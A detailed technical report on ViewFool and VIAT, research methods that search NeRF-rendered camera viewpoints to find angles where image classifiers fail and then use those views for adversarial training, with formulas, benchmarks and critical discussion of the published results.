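# ViewFool and VIAT: Yinpeng Dong's work on adversarial viewpoints and viewpoint-invariant training

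## What was known by 2022 about recognising objects from unusual angles

ViewFool and VIAT are two methods for studying how camera position affects an image classifier, a program that names the object in a picture. ViewFool searches for adversarial viewpoints, which are camera positions from which a classifier misnames an object that it recognises from ordinary positions. VIAT, short for Viewpoint-Invariant Adversarial Training, trains classifiers on pictures from such positions. Yinpeng Dong of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Shouwei Ruan of Beihang University and colleagues presented the search in *ViewFool* (2022) at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, with Dong as first author and Ruan as second. Ruan was first author and Dong second when they and colleagues presented VIAT in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) at the computer vision conference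 ICCV.

Dong has been an assistant professor at Tsinghua University's College of AI since February 2025, according to the university's page *Yinpeng DONG*. Before that, Dong completed a doctorate and three years of postdoctoral work in Tsinghua's computer science department. Dong lists machine learning and AI safety as main research interests, and many of Dong's papers are about attacks on neural networks and defences against them.

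### Photographs and their habits

The classifiers in this report learned from ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014) gathered photographs from Flickr and other search engines for the competition that made ImageNet the standard test, and labelled each with one of 1,000 categories. A classifier assigns a probability to every category, and its top-1 accuracy is the share of test pictures for which the correct category gets the highest probability.

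People choose the angle when they take a photograph. Hardly anyone photographs a television from behind, as *Objaverse* (2022) remarks, so ImageNet contains few such images. Photographers also tend to centre the subject, which *Corner Cases* (2025) describes as a bias of classification datasets in general. Mugs and soap dispensers in ImageNet mostly stand on tables. *Are we done with object recognition?* (2017) compared these images with video of objects shown to the iCub robot, and found that the networks failed at regular intervals, whenever the object tilted away from the vertical.

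Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, found that training on a million photographs does not teach a classifier to disregard position in general. They shifted or resized 1,000 ImageNet pictures by one pixel. The top answer changed in roughly 5% to 14% of cases with ordinary crops, depending on the network, and in close to 30% for some networks when the picture was shrunk and placed on a black background. Training had already included random shifts and changes of size. Azulay and Weiss concluded that the networks had learned to ignore a shift only in pictures that resemble typical training photographs, and that skipping positions between layers made the problem worse. Rotation in three dimensions is harder still for a classifier to handle, because it brings different surfaces into view, which shifting or turning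 a flat photograph cannot imitate.

Most research on deliberately fooling classifiers concerned adversarial examples in which an attacker adds a tiny change to a picture, calculated pixel by pixel to make one particular model fail. In *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020) allowed each colour value to move by at most 8/255 of its range, which was enough to reduce an ordinary network's accuracy from 94.81% to zero on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Such noise almost never arises by accident, but an odd camera position can occur on any street, and it changes nearly every pixel by a large amount while leaving the object as it was. "Adversarial" in "adversarial viewpoint" therefore refers to the search for failures, whether or not an attacker is present.

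### Searching the poses of 3D models

In *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018, published at the CVPR conference in 2019), Alcorn, Li and colleagues ran such a search on synthetic objects. They bought about 100 3D models and kept the 30 best, each from a different ImageNet class related to road traffic, such as school bus or traffic light. A graphics program drew each object against a plain background in a pose set by three rotation angles (yaw, pitch and roll) and three shifts in position. Turning an object before a fixed camera gives much the same picture as moving the camera around it, so these are in effect viewpoint parameters.

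The main classifier, Google's Inception-v3, scored 83.23% on 36 common views of each object, against 77.45% on ImageNet itself, so rendering the objects evidently did not by itself make them hard to recognise. Alcorn and colleagues then chose poses at random, with every rotation equally likely and the object anywhere within a long stretch of the camera's field of view. The classifier's accuracy on the median object was 3.09%.

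That number covers a very large range of poses, including buses upside down and buses far off and small in the frame. A driver would seldom see much of this range, and the correct answers clustered at poses near the camera. The tests of small changes are probably closer to practice. Alcorn and colleagues started from poses that the classifier got right, changed one pose parameter at a time, trying 100 changes for each, and recorded the smallest change that produced an error. The typical value was 10.31 degrees of yaw, 8.02 of pitch or 9.17 of roll. These starting poses came from the random search, so many of them may already have been awkward.

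Poses found by attacking one model also fooled others, an effect called transfer. AlexNet, an older network, misclassified 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with high confidence, and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4%. The AlexNet result is weak evidence of transfer, because AlexNet also misclassified 99.67% of random poses of the same objects. YOLOv3, an object detector trained on a different dataset, had an error rate of 75.5%, which is better evidence that the models share a weakness.

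Alcorn and colleagues also retrained AlexNet with the difficult poses added to its training pictures. Its error rate on random poses of the 30 objects used in training fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven objects from the same classes that were not used in training, it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%, so the network had learned to recognise the 30 objects but had learned very little about rotation in general. Alcorn and colleagues thought that training on many more 3D objects might help, but they considered networks with some built-in information about three dimensions more promising.

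*Objaverse*, a library of 818,000 3D models, later allowed a much broader version of the test, using pictures of objects from about 1,200 categories in twelve random orientations each. It tested seven versions of CLIP, a model trained on images and text together. The most accurate version named 32.9% of the pictures correctly, but it named 52.1% of the objects correctly in at least one orientation. Even a classifier that made errors at random would do better with twelve tries than with one, so the gap alone doesn't show that the errors came from the unusual orientations. Still, the low accuracy across all pictures suggests that training on far more web images had not solved the problem.

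### ObjectNet: real objects, random angles

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built *ObjectNet* from photographs rather than drawings. They paid workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to photograph objects in their own homes. The worker's phone displayed a box in the desired orientation over the camera view, and the worker lined the object up with it. The researchers chose the room (one of four), the viewpoint (from above, at 45 degrees or from the side) and the rotation (one of 50) at random. Workers could match a rotation to within about 20 degrees. Of the 95,824 photographs they sent in, 50,000 passed checking. These cover 313 classes of household object, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. The dataset deliberately has no training set.

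Six leading classifiers from 2012 to 2018 all scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on the shared classes than on ImageNet. One of them, ResNet-152, had 29% top-1 accuracy. In a preliminary test, seven human annotators reached about 95%, so most of the photographs were not unreasonably hard to recognise.

ObjectNet changes the background and the individual objects as well as the angle, so it is harder to tell how much of the fall in accuracy comes from the angle. Barbu and colleagues found that accuracy differed by about 20 points between the best and worst rotations, and by about 15 points each for viewpoint and background. Some of the 20 points must be due to chance, because they ranked the rotations separately for each class before averaging, and each class had only some 160 photographs spread over 50 rotations, or about three per rotation. Still, accuracy returned most of the way to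 its ImageNet level when they counted only the favourable settings. Retraining the last layer of ResNet-152 on ObjectNet photographs raised its accuracy from 29% to 39% with eight examples per class and to 50% with 64, a much smaller gain than such retraining usually brings.

Both studies showed the weakness, but each had a limitation that Dong and colleagues set out to address with ViewFool. Alcorn and colleagues could search for an object's worst pose only if they had a 3D model of it, and a purchased model of a bus may not match any real bus. ObjectNet uses real objects, but its photographs are fixed, so researchers can use it to measure average performance over random angles but not to find the angle from which a particular chair is hardest to recognise. Finding that angle for a real object requires a way to produce images of it from any position.

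### Drawing an object from new angles: NeRF

Computer graphics supplied a way to get them. *NeRF* (Mildenhall, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2020) introduced the neural radiance field, a small neural network that stores the appearance of one object or scene. It is built from ordinary photographs and the camera's position and direction for each. If nobody recorded the camera positions, existing software can estimate them from the photographs. One synthetic example, a drum kit, used 100 views from a hemisphere around it.

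The network takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour and a density, which is how strongly the material at that point blocks light. Density depends only on the point, so the object's shape does not change with the viewing direction. Colour can also depend on the direction, which allows for reflections on shiny surfaces.

To draw a pixel, the program sends a ray from the camera through that pixel, picks $N$ points along it and obtains the colour and density at each. The colour of the pixel is then a weighted sum:

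$$\hat{C}(\mathbf{r}) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} T_i\,\bigl(1 - e^{-\tau_i \delta_i}\bigr)\,\mathbf{c}_i, \qquad T_i = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_{j=1}^{i-1} \tau_j \delta_j\Bigr)$$

Here $\hat{C}(\mathbf{r})$ is the pixel colour computed for the ray $\mathbf{r}$, $\mathbf{c}_i$ is the colour at the $i$-th point, $\tau_i$ is the density there and $\delta_i$ is the distance to the next point. The bracket is the share of light stopped at point $i$, which is zero in empty air and almost one in something solid. $T_i$ is the share that gets past all the points in front of point $i$. Suppose a ray passes through air and then meets two solid points, each with density times distance equal to 2. The air has weight 0, the first solid point 0.86 and the second only 0.12, because the first blocks most of its light.

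Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the pixels this sum produces and those in the photographs. To get sharp pictures, Mildenhall and colleagues also had to feed in the coordinates as sines and cosines of many frequencies, which helps the network capture fine detail, and use a first, coarse network to decide where along the ray a second one should take most of its samples.

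A NeRF made from photographs of an object can show it from viewpoints that were never photographed. This report calls any picture produced by a NeRF a rendered image. A rendered image can differ from a real photograph taken from the same viewpoint. This reality gap matters when studying a classifier's errors, because a smear in the rendering, rather than the angle, may cause a mistake.

### Training against the worst case

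The standard defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training: find the inputs that make the model fail, then train on them. As a formula it is a minimum over a maximum, hence "minimax". With $\eta_i$ for the change that an attacker adds to a picture, it reads

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\eta_i \in S}\ L\bigl(f_\theta(x_i + \eta_i),\, y_i\bigr)$$

where $x_i$ is one of $n$ training pictures, $y_i$ its correct label, $f_\theta$ the classifier with adjustable weights $\theta$, and $S$ the set of permitted changes. The loss $L$ is large when the classifier gives the right label a low probability. The inner maximum looks for the most damaging change to each picture, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights so that even this change does little damage. In practice the two steps alternate, and the inner one is only ever an approximation.

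A model can overfit to the approximation used to train it. In CIFAR-10 experiments that Dong and colleagues reported in 2020, a network trained against a fast one-step attack kept 79.86% accuracy under that type of attack, but other attacks with the same limits on pixel changes cut its accuracy to about 0.1% or less. A network trained against a stronger attack, which takes many small steps, kept 48.26% accuracy when each picture was tested with every attack in the evaluation.

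Their proposal, adversarial distributional training, replaces the single worst change with a probability distribution over damaging changes:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{p(\eta_i)}\ \Bigl\{\mathbb{E}_{p(\eta_i)}\bigl[L(f_\theta(x_i + \eta_i),\, y_i)\bigr] + \lambda\, H\bigl(p(\eta_i)\bigr)\Bigr\}$$

The first term in the braces is the average loss over changes drawn from the distribution $p$. The second is the entropy $H$, which measures how widely $p$ spreads, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. An average cannot exceed the largest value it contains, so without the entropy term $p$ would shrink to the single worst point and the method would reduce to the old one. The entropy term favours a wider $p$, so the classifier has to handle a whole region of attacks.

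The simplest version draws samples from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, squeezes them into the permitted range and improves the distribution's centre and width step by step. It modestly raised accuracy over all attacks, from 48.26% to 50.56%, with almost no change on clean pictures. But with five samples per step, the search for attacks takes roughly five times as much computation. The weight $\lambda$ also needs tuning. In one variant, increasing it generally improved robustness up to a point, but did harm beyond that.

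The attack in the formula doesn't have to be a change of pixels. If the six viewpoint parameters replace $\eta_i$ and a NeRF's rendered image replaces the altered picture, the inner maximum becomes the problem that ViewFool tries to solve. Adding back the outer minimum gives the training objective of VIAT.

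## How ViewFool searches for camera positions that cause errors (2022)

ViewFool works on one object and one classifier at a time. The researchers fit a NeRF to pictures of the object, search its rendered images for adversarial viewpoints, and check the result against actual pictures of the object. In slides for a talk on the method, Dong and colleagues explained that this matters in practice because a self-driving car may cause an accident if it fails to recognise a truck from a rare angle.

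### A distribution over six numbers

For a classifier $f$ and an object with correct label $y$, ViewFool looks for the distribution $p(\mathbf{v})$ of viewpoints that solves

$$\max_{p(\mathbf{v})}\ \Bigl\{\mathbb{E}_{p(\mathbf{v})}\bigl[L(f(\mathcal{R}(\mathbf{v})),\, y)\bigr] + \lambda\, H\bigl(p(\mathbf{v})\bigr)\Bigr\}$$

Here $\mathbf{v}$ is the six viewpoint parameters and $\mathcal{R}(\mathbf{v})$ is the image rendered from that viewpoint. The loss $L$, the entropy $H$ and its weight $\lambda$ serve the same purposes as in adversarial distributional training.

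Dong and colleagues preferred a spread of viewpoints to a single worst one for practical reasons. Nobody can position a camera to match six prescribed values exactly, so an adversarial viewpoint is of little use in the physical world unless nearby viewpoints also cause errors. A spread also reduces the effect of the reality gap, because a flaw in the NeRF's rendering is unlikely to fool the classifier across a whole region of viewpoints.

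The camera starts four units from the centre of the coordinate system. Yaw moves it around the object and can take any value from −180° to 180°. Pitch rotates the image clockwise or anticlockwise and ranges from −30° to 30°. Roll moves the camera up or down around the object and ranges from 20° to 160°. The camera can also shift by up to one unit towards or away from the object and by up to half a unit along each of the other two axes. Dong and colleagues chose these limits to keep the object recognisable to people, but they used their own judgement and did not test this with volunteers.

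A Gaussian distribution has no limits, so ViewFool runs the search on an unlimited variable $\mathbf{u}$ and squeezes it into the permitted range:

$$\mathbf{v} = \mathbf{a}\cdot\tanh(\mathbf{u}) + \mathbf{b}, \qquad \mathbf{u} \sim \mathcal{N}(\boldsymbol{\mu}, \boldsymbol{\sigma}^2\mathbf{I})$$

Tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. For each parameter, $\mathbf{a}$ is half the width of the range and $\mathbf{b}$ is its midpoint. The search adjusts twelve numbers, a centre $\mu$ and a width $\sigma$ for each of the six parameters.

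### Searching without differentiating the renderer

A NeRF is differentiable, so in principle the program could use derivatives to find which way to move the camera to increase the loss. But differentiation requires the whole picture at once, which Dong and colleagues found would take more than 300 GB of GPU memory for a 400 × 400 picture. With 128 points along each pixel's ray, the network has to run about 20 million times. Without derivatives, the program can draw the picture a few pixels at a time, which takes less memory.

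They therefore turned to natural evolution strategies (NES), a family of methods that Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2011) set out in *Natural Evolution Strategies*. NES needs only the loss at each sampled point. Moving the centre of a distribution does not change the picture from any particular viewpoint, only how often that viewpoint comes up. The gradient of the average loss is therefore an average of the sampled losses, each multiplied by a weight that depends on the distribution alone:

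$$\nabla_{\mu,\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}[L] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[L\cdot\nabla_{\mu,\sigma}\log\mathcal{N}(u;\mu,\sigma^2)\bigr]$$

The weight for $\mu$ is $\varepsilon/\sigma$, where $\varepsilon$ is the sample's distance from the centre in standard deviations. Dividing by $\sigma$ makes the search unstable, because the steps grow as the distribution narrows around a good point and soon overshoot it. Wierstra and colleagues showed that this plain version cannot settle precisely on the optimum of even a simple one-dimensional curve. They instead use the natural gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the distribution rather than $\mu$ and $\sigma$ themselves. For a Gaussian, the weight for $\mu$ becomes $\sigma\varepsilon$, so the steps shrink along with the distribution.

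The entropy term has an exact formula that can be differentiated directly. Together the two parts give the directions in which ViewFool changes the centre and the width:

$$g_\mu = \mathbb{E}\bigl[L\,\sigma\varepsilon - 2\lambda\tanh(u)\bigr], \qquad g_\sigma = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[L\,\frac{\sigma(\varepsilon^2-1)}{2} + \lambda\,\frac{1 - 2\tanh(u)\,\sigma\varepsilon}{\sigma}\Bigr]$$

The main text of *ViewFool* has a minus sign before $\lambda$ in the formula for the width, but the derivation in its appendix requires a plus.

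An example with yaw alone shows how one update works. The range is ±180°, so $a$ is 180° and $b$ is zero, and $\mu = 0.5$ puts the centre at 180° × tanh(0.5), or 83°. With $\sigma = 0.1$, samples at $\varepsilon = +1$ and $\varepsilon = -1$ correspond to yaws of 97° and 68°. If the loss is 3 at 97° and 1 at 68°, the average of $L\sigma\varepsilon$ is (3 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.1)/2 = 0.1, so $\mu$ rises and the centre moves towards 97°, where the classifier does worse. The entropy term pulls the centre back towards the middle of the range, which reduces the 0.1 by about 0.009 when $\lambda = 0.01$. The losses don't affect the width in this case, because both samples lie exactly one standard deviation from the mean, but the entropy term widens the distribution.

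In the experiments, each update used 50 samples, and the search for one object took 100 updates, or about 5,000 rendered images. The method needs only the loss, so it also works on a classifier whose weights are secret if the classifier returns its probabilities.

ViewFool is slow. On one RTX 3090 graphics card, fitting the NeRF took about 6.5 hours per object and the search another 4.5. All the experiments together took about 500 GPU-days, so Dong and colleagues ran each only once. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) reports that the successor, GMVFool, cut the search from eight hours to three minutes on a different card. ViewFool also searches with a single Gaussian, which has one peak, so if a classifier fails both from behind and from above, one run will tend to find only one of the two regions. Dong and colleagues suggested repeated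 runs or a mixture of distributions, and Ruan and colleagues later used a mixture in GMVFool.

### Tests on 100 synthetic objects

Dong and colleagues tested the method on 100 synthetic objects from BlenderKit, an online library of 3D models, which let them render each object from any viewpoint and compare the true image with the NeRF's version. They fitted each NeRF to 100 images from the upper hemisphere around the object. The classifiers were ResNet-50, a convolutional network that scans an image with small filters, and ViT-B/16, a transformer that cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another.

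The attack success rates below come from searches over all six parameters with $\lambda = 0.01$. The whole-distribution column uses 100 sampled viewpoints per object. The last two columns use only the central viewpoint, first as a rendered image and then as a picture drawn from the original 3D model, which the paper calls the "real" image.

| Classifier | Random viewpoints | ViewFool's whole distribution | Central viewpoint, rendered by NeRF | Central viewpoint, original 3D model |
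|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 54% | 89% | 98% | 91% |
| ViT-B/16 | 48% | 82% | 92% | 88% |

Some of these errors have little to do with the search, because Dong and colleagues counted every misclassified image as a success, even if the classifier also misnames the object from ordinary angles. ResNet-50 was right on 80.72% of the pictures used to fit the NeRFs and ViT-B/16 on 79.28%, so each misclassified about a fifth of them before any search began. A smaller test avoided this problem by using only objects that ResNet-50 had recognised, taken from ten videos in Objectron, a dataset of everyday objects filmed in ordinary surroundings. ViewFool found a rendered view that ResNet-50 misclassified for all ten, but without 3D models, these views could not be checked against true pictures.

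Random viewpoints already fail about half the time, so a few random tries would probably find an error for most objects. The 98% is therefore less impressive than it looks. The rise from 54% to 89% across the whole distribution is better evidence for the search, because it means ViewFool found regions where nearly every view fails.

Rotating the camera caused more errors than shifting it. When the camera could only rotate, the central view drawn from the 3D model fooled ResNet-50 on 92% of objects, compared with 46% when it could only shift. In the NeRF's renderings, the figure for shifts was 67%, so many of those apparent failures came from the NeRF's flaws and not from the camera's position. With rotation limited to a quarter of its normal range, which still allows 45° of yaw either way, the NeRF's rendering of the central view fooled ResNet-50 on 79% of objects.

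Another comparison weakens the idea that the third dimension is the main problem. With yaw and roll fixed, the remaining parameters can only rotate, shift, resize and crop a nearly flat picture. This restricted search still had a success rate of 77% across the distribution and 85% at its centre, compared with 89% and 98% for the full search. The fixed view was level with the object instead of slightly above it, which may have made the object harder to recognise than usual. Even so, ResNet-50 often failed without being shown a new side of the object.

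The rendered and true pictures usually led to the same wrong answer. In both, ResNet-50 called a Granny Smith apple a tennis ball and a sofa a wallet. But it called a street sign a spatula in the rendered picture and got the true picture right. The NeRFs' typical pixel error ranged from about 0.7% of the brightness range for a letter opener to about 6% for a typewriter keyboard.

### What the entropy term adds

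Raising $\lambda$ from zero to 0.01 increased the standard deviation of yaw from 4.6° to 21.6° in the attack on ResNet-50. The success rate over the whole distribution fell from 92% to 89%, since a wider region includes more harmless views. At $\lambda = 1$, the standard deviation rose only slightly further, to 23.9°, but the success rate dropped to 77%.

Dong and colleagues argued that spreading out the viewpoints helps an attack carry over from rendered images to true pictures. With ViT-B/16, the success rate on true pictures rose from 77% without the entropy term to 88% with it. With ResNet-50, it rose from 87% to 91%, a difference of four objects in a single run, which could easily be chance. They also moved the camera at random by up to 10% of each range, or 36° of yaw in either direction, and found that viewpoints found with the entropy term remained more effective.

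### Transfer to other classifiers

Viewpoints found by attacking ResNet-50 also fooled nine other classifiers, with success rates from 60% for Swin-B, a transformer, to 90% for Mixer-B, which uses neither convolutions nor attention. The classifiers evidently share many of the viewpoints that cause errors. Mixer-B is weaker evidence of this because it recognised only 49.66% of natural views, according to figures Dong and colleagues published with their code. Swin-B recognised 88.78%, so its error rate rose from about 11% to 60% on viewpoints chosen to fool a very different network.

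Dong and colleagues also credited the entropy term with better transfer. This holds for viewpoints found against ResNet-50, where the term raised the success rate on all nine models by 1.4 to 6.1 percentage points. For viewpoints found against ViT-B/16, it raised the rate on six models but lowered it on three.

### Real objects and a phone

In the physical test, Dong and colleagues used eight objects: two miniature warplanes, a miniature school bus, a pineapple, a keyboard, a shoe, an orange and a French loaf. They placed each object on white paper, took 100 photographs of it with a handheld phone and fitted a NeRF to the photographs. They then searched for viewpoints that would make ResNet-50 misclassify the object, filmed it from positions around the central viewpoint and tested 100 frames of the video.

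ResNet-50 misclassified every frame of the school bus, the keyboard, the shoe and one warplane. It also misclassified 99% of the frames of the loaf, 95% of those of the pineapple and 81% of those of the other warplane. It never misclassified the orange, probably because an orange looks much the same from every side. In the frames that Dong and colleagues printed, ResNet-50 labeled the bus a harmonica and the pineapple a plate.

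Neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical, so the test is closer to eight observations than to 800. Dong and colleagues also gave no error rate for video from ordinary positions, so it is hard to tell how much the search contributed. But the test shows that viewpoints found on a NeRF can also cause errors on a real camera, even when a person holds it only roughly in the right place.

They then tried a chair, another keyboard, a street sign and a traffic light without white paper beneath them. They reported success on all four, but showed example photographs instead of error rates. The classifier labelled the chair "board" in both the NeRF's rendered image and the photographs. It also misclassified the traffic light in both, but as "syringe" in the rendered image and with labels such as "canoe" and "missile" in the photographs.

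### The ImageNet-V benchmark

Running the search separately for every classifier would have taken almost 19 GPU-days per classifier (4.5 hours for each of 100 objects), even with the NeRFs already made. Dong and colleagues instead created ImageNet-V, a fixed set of images that anyone can use. It contains 10,000 rendered images, 100 of each object, from viewpoints sampled from the distributions found against ResNet-50. The transfer test used the same distributions, so ImageNet-V extends that test to more models but does not independently confirm it.

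They evaluated 40 classifiers on ImageNet-V and on 10,000 natural views of objects. *ViewFool* puts most of them at 70% to 80% on the natural views. The table that Dong and colleagues published with the code is less tidy, with 18 in that range, eight above it and 14 below. On ImageNet-V none reached 50%. Some of the results are:

| Classifier | Natural views | ImageNet-V |
|---|---|---|
| MAE ViT-H | 83.67% | 49.85% |
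| Swin-L | 89.97% | 47.40% |
| ViT-L/16 | 86.04% | 37.67% |
| ResNet-152 | 82.16% | 30.41% |
| Swin-T | 78.80% | 26.58% |
| ResNet-50 | 78.11% | 23.56% |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix and DeepAugment | 72.98% | 23.10% |
| ResNet-18 | 61.08% | 15.15% |
| ResNet-50 with mildest pixel-level adversarial training | 38.12% | 8.21% |

ResNet-50's 23.56% accuracy is inconsistent with the earlier experiment, where the 89% attack success rate implies about 11% accuracy on these viewpoints. Different trained weights might explain the discrepancy.

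Larger models generally did better than smaller ones of the same design, and transformers got all the best scores. The top model, MAE ViT-H, is a very large transformer that was first trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures. But some of the transformers' lead comes from their size and general accuracy. Swin-T is about as accurate as ResNet-50 on natural views and only three points ahead of it on ImageNet-V.

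The viewpoints may also favour transformers, since Dong and colleagues selected them to fool a convolutional network. But this cannot fully explain the difference, because in the transfer test, viewpoints found against the transformer ViT-B/16 fooled the two other transformers 59% and 69% of the time, and the six convolutional networks between 74% and 83% of the time.

Standard methods for making a classifier more robust did not help. ResNet-50 scored slightly lower with AugMix and DeepAugment, which train a network on distorted copies of its pictures, than without them, whether they were used separately or together. Three versions of ResNet-50 adversarially trained against pixel changes scored between 6% and 8%. They also scored only 27% to 38% on the natural views, so their low scores reflect difficulty with these pictures in general as well as with the angles.

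The benchmark covers a narrow part of ImageNet. Its 100 objects belong to 85 of the 1,000 classes, and four of them are sofas. All the objects are rigid, so there are no animals, which change shape as they move. Every background is white, so the images lack surroundings that may help or mislead a classifier, such as the street around a street sign. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often they will fail in real use.

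ViewFool did not include a defence, but Dong and colleagues suggested using its viewpoints as training data. VIAT later trained models on viewpoints found by GMVFool. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* reports that this raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 28.15% to 38.96% on the ImageNet-V classes covered by its training.

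## How VIAT trains classifiers on the views they get wrong (2023)

Adversarial training has to repeat its search for bad angles as the classifier changes, because a classifier that has learned to handle one bad angle may still fail at another. ViewFool was too slow for this. At eight hours per object, one round over the 900 objects used to train VIAT would have taken 300 days on one V100 graphics card.

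The other obstacle was ViewFool's use of a single Gaussian. Ruan and colleagues plotted ResNet-50's loss for a forklift over yaw and pitch and found several separate peaks. In the views they printed, the network misclassified the forklift as a spotlight, a stopwatch and binoculars. A classifier trained on the views around one peak could learn to classify those correctly and still fail on views around the other peaks.

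### GMVFool: several groups of viewpoints at once

GMVFool, the search inside VIAT, replaces the single Gaussian with a mixture of $K$ of them:

$$p(\mathbf{u}) = \omega_1\,\mathcal{N}_1(\mathbf{u}) + \omega_2\,\mathcal{N}_2(\mathbf{u}) + \dots + \omega_K\,\mathcal{N}_K(\mathbf{u})$$

As in ViewFool, tanh then maps $\mathbf{u}$ into the permitted range of viewpoints. Each component, a Gaussian $\mathcal{N}_k$, has its own centre and width for each of the six viewpoint parameters. Its weight $\omega_k$ is the probability that a sample comes from it. With $K = 15$, the search adjusts 195 numbers, whereas ViewFool adjusts 12.

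To draw a viewpoint, the program picks a component at random according to the weights and then samples from that component. The resulting loss changes the centre and width of that component only, by much the same NES rules as in ViewFool. The weights change in the direction

$$g_{\omega_k} = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\gamma_k\Bigl(\frac{L}{\omega_k} - \lambda\Bigr)\Bigr]$$

where $\gamma_k$ is 1 if the sample came from component $k$ and 0 otherwise. The first part works out to the component's average loss. Suppose two components both have weight 0.5, with average losses of 3 and 1. Leaving out the tiny effect of $\lambda$, a step of size 0.1 raises the weights to 0.8 and 0.6, and rescaling them to add up to one gives 0.57 and 0.43. The search then samples more often where the classifier does worse.

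Nothing in these formulas pushes the components apart, so whether they cover different regions depends on where they start and on chance. According to *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, the extended version of the ICCV paper, spare components overlap or fade away when an object has few bad regions.

GMVFool uses a mixture to cover more of the views that classifiers get wrong. Ruan and colleagues published curves in which its distribution has several peaks where ViewFool's has one. The mixture is no stronger as an attack. ViewFool's views fooled ResNet-50 91.50% of the time, and GMVFool's views with five components did so 91.56% of the time. Against Swin-B, the rates were 73.85% for ViewFool and 70.16% for GMVFool.

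They also reported that the entropy rose from −10.17 with one component to −0.69 with five, but this is weak evidence. Five components of a given width can add at most ln 5, or 1.6, to the entropy of one, but the reported rise is 9.5, close to six times ln 5 (9.7). The rise with three components, 6.4, is also close to six times ln 3 (6.6). In *Appendix*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues derived the entropy for one viewpoint parameter and then summed over all six, which would count the choice of component six times. If that is how they got the figures, the calculated entropy would have risen about as much even if all five components had coincided.

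### Where the speed came from

GMVFool took three minutes per object on the same type of card, about 160 times faster than ViewFool. The mixture can't explain the speedup, because both methods rendered the same number of images. VIAT's initial search draws 100 views in each of 50 updates, or 5,000 images per object, as Dong and colleagues did for ViewFool. If the timings refer to these settings, ViewFool took almost six seconds per image and GMVFool about 0.04 seconds.

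Nearly all of the gain must therefore come from the renderer. GMVFool uses Instant-NGP, a fast variant of NeRF that stores much of an object's appearance in lookup tables and so needs a much smaller network. Ruan and colleagues used the same renderer when they tried ViewFool inside VIAT, and training was evidently feasible that way too. The mixture also saves some time, since ViewFool would need several runs to cover several regions.

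### The training loop

VIAT's objective is adversarial distributional training with viewpoints in place of pixel changes:

$$\min_{\mathbf{W}}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{p(\mathbf{v}_i)}\ \Bigl\{\mathbb{E}_{p(\mathbf{v}_i)}\bigl[L(f_{\mathbf{W}}(\mathcal{R}(\mathbf{v}_i)),\, y_i)\bigr] + \lambda\, H\bigl(p(\mathbf{v}_i)\bigr)\Bigr\}$$

Here $\mathbf{W}$ stands for the classifier's weights and $N$ for the number of training objects.

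ImageNet does not show the same object from many sides, so Ruan and colleagues built IM3D, a set of 1,000 synthetic objects, ten for each of 100 ImageNet classes. They rendered each object in Blender from viewpoints in the upper hemisphere and fitted an Instant-NGP model to the images. The typical pixel error ranged from 0.4% of the brightness range for apples to 3.6% for traffic lights. They used nine objects in each class for training and one for testing.

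The classifier first trains on ImageNet photographs of the 100 classes until it stops improving. GMVFool then runs 50 updates for every training object. In each later epoch, or pass through the training data, it picks one object per class at random and runs ten more updates from where that object's last search ended. The other eight objects in the class keep their old distributions.

This makes an epoch short enough to be practical. At three minutes per object, a full search over 900 objects takes 45 hours, while running a fifth of the updates for 100 objects should take about one hour. But over 60 epochs each object gets a new search only six or seven times, so the classifier trains mostly on views chosen to fool an earlier version of itself. Ruan and colleagues argued that the mixture covers a wide enough range of viewpoints to stay useful for several epochs.

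VIAT samples views of an object from the object's own distribution half the time and from that of another object in the same class the other half. Ruan and colleagues introduced this sharing because the distributions narrowed late in training and the classifier overfitted to the few remaining views. Sharing works only if the classifier fails at similar angles for objects in the same class. As evidence, they show loss plots for four sofas. These plots look alike, but those for lamps or telephones may vary more.

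The program then renders the chosen views and mixes them with ImageNet photographs, one rendered image for every 32 photographs. The classifier trains on this mixture in the ordinary way for 60 epochs.

Ruan and colleagues chose $K = 15$ and a sharing probability of 0.5 because these settings gave the best accuracy against GMVFool. IM3D has no validation set, so they probably chose the settings on the same 100 objects they used for testing, which would slightly inflate the results.

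### What each ingredient adds

The main test compares VIAT with simpler ways of adding rendered images to the training data. "Usual views" are angles common in ImageNet photographs of each class, such as a hot dog seen from above. The ImageNet columns cover only the 100 classes.

| Training | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-50, GMVFool's views | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, GMVFool's views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
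| Photographs only | 85.60% | 8.98% | 92.88% | 29.10% |
| Plus usual views | 85.76% | 19.30% | 92.78% | 46.48% |
| Plus random views | 85.82% | 33.52% | 92.78% | 67.34% |
| VIAT with ViewFool inside | 85.66% | 58.75% | 92.70% | 82.03% |
| VIAT with GMVFool inside | 85.70% | 59.61% | 92.56% | 83.13% |

Accuracy on photographs hardly changed, whereas adversarial training against pixel changes usually lowers it. The large share of photographs in the training mixture probably helped.

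Training on random views accounts for about half of ResNet-50's gain of 51 percentage points and for 38 of ViT-B/16's 54 points. Even training on the usual views added 10 points for ResNet-50 and 17 for ViT-B/16, so some of that improvement did not come from odd angles. The classifiers were probably also learning what synthetic objects look like.

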